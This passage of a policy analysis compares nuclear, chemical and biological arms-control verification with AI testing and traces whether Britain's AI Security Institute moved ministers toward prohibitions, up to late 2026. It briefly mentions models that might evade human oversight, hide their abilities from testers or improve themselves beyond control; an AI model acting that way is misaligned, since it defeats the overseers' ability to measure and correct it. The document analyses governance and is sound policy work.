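The UN's disarmament conference in Geneva revived the plan for an international network in July 1976, when it set up what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts. *Work of the Seismological Expert Group Established by the United Nations* (Husebye and Ringdal, 1978) reports that the Group's first recommendations, in March 1978, included a network of more than 50 observatories. No negotiation on a complete ban was close to success, and for most of the next 15 years there were no negotiations. The Group continued its work and had met 32 times by August 1991, according to its parent body, the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

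The Group also designed and tried out several versions of a monitoring system. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes trials in 1984 and 1991, in which countries exchanged real data, and plans for a third, larger trial. Ringdal (1996) concluded from the third trial that an international staff could run a shared data centre efficiently, but that recruiting countries took much longer than the organisers had expected and often depended on money and training from richer governments. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the history from the 1958 conference through these trials to the present monitoring system.

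Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 and produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It extended the ban to underground tests, which NSF (1996), the US government's science-funding agency, called the most controversial part to verify. The treaty's verification system includes 170 seismic stations, the top of the range that Penney proposed in 1958. Of these, 50 are main stations that send data continuously and 120 are auxiliary.

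The Group's work is the strongest precedent for Britain's decision to build up AI testing first, because two years of negotiation would hardly have been enough to design a worldwide network from nothing. But good seismology had existed since the late 1960s, and the treaty came only after the Cold War ended and the US Congress imposed a pause on nuclear testing. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. The holdouts include the United States and China, which have signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations work without the treaty and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions under the UN Charter, not the treaty. On-site inspections, the subject of the 1963 quarrel, cannot start until the treaty takes effect.

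### Germs, chemicals and landmines

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no system for checking compliance. Britain had proposed a separate ban on germ weapons in 1968 so that arguments about inspecting chemical weapons would not hold it up. Nobody could then detect a violation from a distance, and the tanks that grow germs for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union began expanding a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. The United States accused them of violating the treaty in 1980, a leading Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia faced no penalty. Negotiators tried to add verification to the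 treaty in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

The history of the germ weapons ban shows the danger of banning first and measuring later, but not that the ban was useless. Most countries seem to have kept it, and nobody knows how many would have built the weapons without it. There is still no reliable way to inspect for them, so governments that had waited for one would still have no ban.

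States developed ways to verify a chemical weapons ban while they were negotiating it. Chemists could already identify nerve agents in a sample, and factories and stockpiles were large enough to inspect. But nobody knew whether inspectors could do the work without learning commercial and military secrets. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain practised short-notice inspections at its military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, created a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, which opened when the treaty came into force in 1997. States therefore agreed to the ban on the basis of trial inspections, before the inspectorate existed.

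The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good record on declared weapons. Scher and colleagues note that states have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The treaty also lets one member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but Baker and colleagues report that no member has ever done so. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The inspectorate's investigators later found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other members imposed only a mild punishment, suspending Syria's vote in 2021.

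The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has no inspectorate and relies on governments to report their own stockpiles once a year. A coalition of campaign groups publishes an annual report on who is still using mines. The campaigners did not need a laboratory, because anyone can recognise a mine. They made the weapon shameful, and trade in it almost stopped, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. When Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines two years earlier, its only punishment was criticism from other members. Shame also has less effect when a country feels threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

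| Agreement | What states could measure when they agreed | Who built the measurement, and when | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water, but not small underground ones with confidence | Each government, before the ban; underground methods improved afterwards | Some underground tests leaked debris across borders; protests but no penalties |
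| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Yields to about a factor of two, with a large error from the rock | Each government, before and after; a joint experiment in 1988 | The United States alleged breaches, mostly because of its own formula |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Underground tests down to a small size | An international expert group, over the 20 years before | North Korea, which has not signed, tested six times; the network detected all six, and the UN imposed sanctions |
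| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little | Nobody | A huge Soviet programme; leaks and defectors exposed it, and no penalty followed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemicals, stockpiles and factories | Governments held trials during the talks; the treaty created the inspectorate | Investigators identified Syria, which lost its vote |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Mines in the ground, which anyone can identify | Campaign groups, during and after | Occasional use by members; criticism only |

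The middle columns do not support a rule that measurement must come first. They suggest that a ban works better if someone can see violations, and that a treaty can fund the inspectors it needs. The clearest failure was the ban on germ weapons, which had no measurement before, during or after its negotiation.

### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, and all of these systems had grown out of weaker ones. Inspectors of civilian nuclear sites at first concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which led governments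 to strengthen the rules considerably. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake.

Baker concludes from this that states should set up an early, incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that they can expand quickly if politics allows. He adds that they first need affordable inspection methods that protect secrets. With that preparation, he thinks, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. His conclusion covers the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Like uranium, these chips have a location and an owner, and people can inspect them, as Scher and Thiergart also argue. Baker's nuclear cases do not show that anyone can verify what a model is able to do. One of his example rules would stop training when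 a model's hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark", but no such benchmark exists yet.

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground on other continents, so Britain could measure Soviet tests from Scotland. The 1963 test ban treaty could do without inspectors because each side could watch the other from home. No ban on an AI ability could work that way, because a model that can design a weapon sits on its developer's servers and looks like any other file. An outsider learns what it can do only by running it or by being harmed by its use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that detects harm before it happens. It adds that research into the internal workings of models does not yet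 give evidence that all experts would accept.

The yield dispute also had a correct answer, because every explosion released a definite amount of energy. Scientists could estimate it from seismometer readings, a crushed cable or a crater, and when the estimates disagreed, they could trace the error to the rock. A model's measured ability changes with the tools, instructions and time that its testers provide, and scientists have no physical evidence like a crater to check it against. In an AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment, each country would test one of the other's models under observation. This could still reveal errors in method like the one that turned 150 kilotons into an estimate of 467, but it could not give the two sides a true value to correct their tests against.

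Of these treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention deals with the danger most like an AI capability, because the equipment has peaceful uses and a small team can hide it. In more than 50 years, negotiators have been unable to agree on how to verify compliance. That is a more worrying precedent than nuclear testing for a red line on what AI systems can do. Nuclear testing is the better guide to a limit on training compute, where states could start by counting chips in the largest data centres and add stricter checks later, as they did with missiles.

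## Whether testing led Britain toward prohibitions or replaced them

Seismologists could monitor a complete nuclear test ban nearly three decades before governments agreed on one. The argument for testing AI first depends on the more hopeful prediction that governments will draw red lines once they can measure dangerous abilities. Britain has tested frontier models longer than any other government, so its record is the best check on that prediction.

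The record has three plausible explanations, and each predicts something different. Testing may have moved Britain toward bans, it may have replaced them, or it may have made little difference because ministers cared more about economic growth and good relations with Washington.

| What to look for | If testing prepares for bans | If testing replaces bans | If growth and Washington decide |
|---|---|---|---|
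| Thresholds | The government publishes them as the tests improve | They always have to wait for more research | They appear when companies and allies accept them |
| Legal powers | Ministers seek them for AISI or a regulator | Ministers say that voluntary access is enough | Bills advance or stall with the economy and American politics |
| Reasons for refusing a limit | A particular gap in measurement, which later closes | Incomplete evidence, or AISI's work on the problem | The cost to growth, or the risk of acting alone |
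| Response to an alarming result | A limit | More testing | Little, unless a crisis or an ally forces a change |

The reasons ministers gave and the order of events are more useful than a count of refusals, because a refused ban fits the last two columns equally well.

### Sunak's two reasons for waiting

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI and proposed no new law. Ministers feared that heavy rules would hold back innovation. A month later they announced the taskforce that became AISI. Britain had decided against binding rules before it had any testers, so testing cannot have caused that decision.

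In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because the government presumed in favour of innovation as a matter of principle. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build its own ability to evaluate models. Better tests would gradually weaken the argument that AI was too poorly understood to regulate. The presumption in favour of innovation would remain, although a frightening enough result might outweigh it.

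In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured, but it named no test result that would show that understanding had matured. Such an open-ended condition is to be expected if testing replaced prohibitions, because ministers can always say that understanding is still immature.

Sunak was also under pressure to focus less on safety. That same month a House of Lords committee said the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that Britain would otherwise lose influence and come to depend on foreign technology companies.

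A Commons committee took testing more seriously and worried about testers' access to models. Its chair, Greg Clark, said in May 2024 that developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models to AISI. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not, according to Wired-Gov, a site that republishes official notices. Public naming is a mild punishment, but it would have given companies a reason to allow access.

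### Thresholds at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul, that same month. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 international partners agreed there that frontier models should not have some abilities "without appropriate mitigations". The text mentions offensive abilities relating to chemical and biological weapons, and the possible ability to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies also promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

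The Seoul summit is the best evidence that testing led Britain toward limits. Six months after opening the first government institute for testing AI, Britain had persuaded other governments to name the AI abilities that worried them, and some of the largest developers had accepted that they should not build some models.

However, the commitments were weaker than a red line. The words "without appropriate mitigations" allow a company to sell a model that has the dangerous ability as long as it adds filters, as Anthropic later did with Claude Fable 5.1. China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Each company also set its own thresholds, so it could move them, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

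In November 2024, after evaluating 16 models, AISI published an essay on its first year that described the steps from testing to limits. An international scientific report, which AISI's staff supported and Yoshua Bengio chaired, would provide a shared account of what AI could already do. The next step was to "define tomorrow's red lines", the capabilities governments did not want models to have. Governments would then need to agree how to track the frontier and respond as models approached or crossed those lines. AISI hoped this would give them a "developed reflex", with the harms and valid ways of detecting them agreed in advance.

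AISI did not see testing as a substitute for limits. It wanted its results to help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene", and it welcomed ministers' plans to give it a statutory footing as a critical step toward the power and independence it needed. Under its plan, unlike in Sunak's argument, governments would define the red lines before working out how to track models against them.

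Two years later, on 18 November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*. They include the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds (the first gap), of statutory powers to get access to models (the second) and of powers to restrict or halt deployment (the seventh). In those two years AISI had built tests of replication, compared ways of catching models that hide their abilities and run joint exercises with other governments, but the government had published no threshold and obtained no power to enforce one.

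### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, committed it to seeking suitable legislation. AISI was then eight months old, and its existence had evidently not stopped Labour from promising binding rules.

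By January 2025 ministers were talking mainly about growth. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described the government's new AI plan as a way to speed up growth and raise living standards. Kyle (2025) wrote that Britain, building on its steps to ensure safety, was "now in a position to harness AI's incredible potential". The letter gives the replacement view a little support, because Kyle used work on safety to justify moving on to growth. But he did not reject any particular limit, and he enclosed the international safety report that AISI had helped to produce.

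Two weeks later, at the AI summit in Paris, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, supported. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Many people suspected that it wanted to please President Trump, who had just taken office. The refusal is little evidence of Britain's position on red lines, because the declaration contained none and campaigners for red lines could have made the same complaint about it.

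Kyle then renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. AISI kept the tests that matter most for bans on AI abilities. It gave up subjects that matter more for bans on particular uses of AI, such as discrimination, but those bans rarely depend on the kind of testing it does.

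In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the promised AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a separate and bitter dispute. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that the United States "fears falling behind China" while Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning. The peer also complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

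Ministers had planned to put AISI on a statutory footing too, so the delay held back the testers as well as any limits on companies. This weakens the view that testing replaced prohibitions. If ministers were relying on AISI to fend off demands for rules, they had good reason to strengthen it, because a tester with legal powers would be a better excuse than one that needed the companies' permission. A wish to avoid upsetting American companies and the White House would explain why both were delayed.

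### Parliament asks for a ban

In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI organised the call. It opposes the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, asking him to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the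 world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

ControlAI's case does not depend on AISI's tests. Its campaigners argue that companies are trying to build something nobody knows how to control, and that proof of the danger might come only after it is built. If so, a government that waits for tests to show the danger would act too late. AISI's view that the science was not yet good enough to certify any model as safe partly supports this argument.

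The bill also has a measurement problem. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, and a court would have to decide whether a developer was trying to build it or only a better model. Drafters could make the bill easier to enforce by choosing a proxy such as training compute, or by placing the burden of proof on developers above a certain size. Britain could make these changes without improving AISI's tests.

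Ministers have two better arguments against a British ban than a lack of tests. One is economic growth. The committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But these gains depend on firms adopting AI, which most could probably do without superintelligence. The figures are therefore a stronger argument against a broad halt to AI development than against Sobel's bill.

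The other argument concerns jurisdiction. The committee found that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the advanced models. AISI likewise wrote in its first-year essay that no country could make AI safe by acting alone. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, so a British ban would have some effect, but the main one might be to move research abroad. This is a good reason to seek an international ban, which the letter's signatories also wanted.

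Some politicians supported a treaty without a ban. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, also wrote to Burnham in September, asking for a multinational treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence". He said he had never thought that governments should ban innovation. Regulating superintelligence would require evaluators far more than prohibiting it would, because officials would have to judge each system instead of stopping all of them.

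Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs time for a short speech. Such bills rarely become law unless the government makes time for them. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. On 18 November the committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

Meanwhile, Burnham's government was developing an international policy. It did not support the Call for Control when 20 countries launched it in September, although the statement contains no ban. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as presenting Britain as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Such disagreement can delay a limit even when tests produce good evidence, because ministers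 must still decide which risks matter.

### The letter and the line in the sand

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which went beyond reporting what current models could do. Burnham read two passages of it to MPs the next day, according to the transcript Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne chairs the committee that had listed the ten gaps.

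In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement. Burnham added that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. That was his own judgement, although The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attributes the words to AISI. In the second passage, the directors said they believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

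In a third passage quoted by The Straits Times, the directors told the prime minister that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI had already been telling companies and governments for two years that its tests could not show a model to be safe.

Some of the warning came from AISI's measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long with a doubling time of eight months and about 5.3 times as long with one of five months.

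Burnham responded by calling on nations to "draw a line in the sand" around the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. In 2023 Sunak had put off regulation, saying that the government did not understand AI well enough. Three years of testing taught the government a great deal about AI, but the uncertainty remained, and AISI's directors described themselves in 2026 as highly uncertain. The biggest change was that the prime minister now thought it dangerous to wait, and Burnham took the directors' uncertainty as a reason to seek limits urgently.

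AISI was one of several influences on Burnham. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, to take services offline a few days earlier, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI the week before, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted more international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and told MPs that people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

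Commentators largely agreed on what had moved Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken both the attack on the DWP and AISI's letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised". Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in his cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Since the attack and the letter came within days of each other, nobody can tell whether the letter alone would have been enough. AISI, an expert body with three years of evidence, was at least ready to advise him when he became willing to listen.

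### Whether any guardrail is a prohibition

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement. He told MPs that they were principles "to start this conversation", so they are not draft treaty text, but they can still be compared with a red line.

| Guardrail | What it asks for | Whether it forbids anything | How someone could check it |
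|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Only if states decide that nobody may build or release a system that fails | Tests of a system's behaviour and of the methods for overseeing it |
| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | No | Company records, reports from victims and whistleblowers |
| Independent checks | Outside experts, possibly working inside companies, examine how developers manage risks | No, unless a bad finding has consequences | Access to models, staff and documents |
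| AI for good | Developers build for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep models from bad actors | Possibly some kinds of release | Checks on who can use a model |

None of the four guardrails is a prohibition as it stands. Burnham's first comes closest, because a system that nobody can control would clearly breach it. If states made it binding and required developers to show that they met it, AISI's assessment implies that the developers of much more capable systems could not yet do so. Those systems could then not be sold, which might have the same effect as the moratorium that Burnham's government declined to support in September. Ministers have not said that they intend this. They could also interpret the guardrail as a duty to have a monitoring plan and an off switch, which most developers would say they already meet.

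Burnham's fourth guardrail could also be stricter than it looks. He told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Developers can't control who uses a model once anyone can download its weights, so applying the principle literally to dangerous models would require states to ban their open release. That would be a difficult demand to make at the G20 because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

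The guardrails are also less specific than the Seoul agreement, in which ministers named help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as abilities of concern. The British proposals came two and a half years and many evaluations later, but the only ability they mention is self-improvement, which Burnham discussed as the reason for acting but did not propose limiting. If testing naturally led to thresholds, the newer text should be more precise. One defence is that broad principles are easier for more governments to accept at the start of a negotiation, and the G20 includes China, which did not sign at Seoul.

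In the announcement, Burnham also offered the companies more testing, with AISI helping on independent evaluation, and asked them to be transparent and responsible. He opened AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami later in December. Just after the speech, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the standards were still expected. Their content will matter a good deal for premise 5. A standard that describes how to test a model would extend what AISI already does, while one that also set a level of ability and specified what must happen above it would be the threshold that AISI promised in 2024.

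Ministers also pointed to the Budget, which had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The prime minister's office did not say how much would go to testing. AISI was already well funded by international standards. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI.

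The new law in the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for neglecting security. These duties fall mostly on organisations that attackers might target, while the companies whose models might help an attacker were asked only to cooperate. Britain was willing to impose new costs on business for security, so a general dislike of regulation cannot fully explain the lack of an AI bill.

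### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. If the cyber tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every five months, they will be more than five times as long by the summit.

Officials have yet to settle what form the compact would take. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what it will be. It says Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami, where Trump hands over the G20 presidency, and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the discussions called the approach close to a coalition of the willing, and another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. The letter from MPs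 and peers had asked for a "coalition of the willing" in September. The government seems to have adopted their diplomatic strategy but not the ban it was meant to achieve.

Washington is the main obstacle to Britain proposing prohibitions. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham told MPs that he used the word "guardrails" partly because it was Trump's phrase and it helped for everyone to be "talking the same language". This fits the view that American politics limits what Britain will propose. A text with specific prohibitions would be harder to present to the White House as an idea it already shared.

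In December 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, argued that Britain could use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against the loss of control over AI, but needed the support of the United States and China. Earlier that year, the institute's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* had argued that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing were too great to ignore. The events of November fit that argument quite well. AISI's tests had shown AI abilities rising for years, but the prime minister changed his position in the week that an attack shut down part of the benefits system. A crisis alone produces haste, but because Britain had AISI, ministers had people to ask about what the new standards should contain.

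The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan interpreted the British plan as an attempt to agree limits on acceptable risk, not to stop AI development (*العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*). This is probably the most generous description that is still accurate. The limits would be real only if the compact said how much risk was too much, and the Commons committee found that ministers had not answered that question.

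The committee proposed that ministers set the limits because they answer to Parliament, with AISI supplying the technical evidence and a new regulator enforcing the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and says that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

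This scheme shows a weakness in premise 5, which treats "governments" as a single actor that measures and then prohibits. In Britain, AISI does the measuring but has no power to prohibit, and the ministers who could ask Parliament for that power have other considerations. Better tests do not give ministers a reason to act on the results. Because Britain has no threshold, AISI could not report that a model had crossed one, so ministers have never had to justify ignoring such a finding.

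### What evidence of displacement would look like

If testing displaced bans, Britain would have adopted limits, or adopted them sooner, without AISI. Nobody can observe what Britain would have done, but displacement should leave evidence in the reasons ministers give, in AISI's conduct and in the behaviour of comparable governments.

The clearest evidence that testing replaced prohibitions would be a minister refusing a specific, workable limit on the ground that AISI was dealing with the problem. Sunak came closest in October 2023, when he offered government testing as the alternative to early legislation. His speech shows that testing helped him justify waiting, but not that he would otherwise have legislated. His government had already declined to do so in March, before it had the means to test AI systems. The reasons ministers gave later were mostly about growth, national security and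 the need for international action, all of which they could have given without AISI.

Testing might also have displaced prohibitions if fear of losing access to models led AISI's staff to avoid findings that would support bans. AISI's statement in October 2026 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements is consistent with this, although a body with no power to mandate anything would probably say so anyway. The letter of 29 November is evidence against it, because AISI's directors told the prime minister, in a document he made public, that the industry's safety techniques might be inadequate. They did not single out any company. Byrne gave MPs an example of the limits of voluntary access, complaining that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. An evaluator with a legal right to publish would be harder to restrict.

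Another sign that testing was replacing prohibitions would be money or jobs that depend on testing continuing without a ban. The Commons committee hopes that Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, and thinks this could bring both growth and influence. Such an industry would probably favour mandatory testing, because it would gain from rules that require checks and gain much less from a ban on the systems it checks. The industry is still mostly an aspiration, but if it develops, testing could later displace prohibition, partly for the sake of economic growth.

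Other governments offer a rough comparison with Britain. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and agreed on bans and a compute threshold before it set up the AI Office to enforce them. The United States created a testing institute at about the same time as Britain, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and kept the institute under a new name. American testers lost a binding rule that supported their work, though their ability to test had not declined. Politics seems to explain all three cases better than testing does. But three governments are too few to prove it, and the EU differs from Britain in many other ways, including a much larger market that companies are reluctant to leave.

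The evidence that testing replaced prohibitions is therefore weak. Testing gave ministers a respectable reason to wait in 2023 and something useful to offer instead of a duty on companies in 2026. The evidence that testing led to prohibitions is also weak. The only agreement that named forbidden abilities, made at Seoul, let companies keep those abilities behind safeguards. AISI expected thresholds to follow, but none have.

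The next few months should be a better test of this question than the last three years were. The committee has asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, by mid-February 2027, and governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months. If ministers accept a regulator with the power to stop a release, and AISI's standards include capability levels that such a regulator could enforce, the institute will have helped to prepare for prohibitions. If they respond to the request for legal powers by citing AISI's larger budget and its offer to evaluate models for any company that agrees, that will be the clearest example yet of testing being used in place of a limit.
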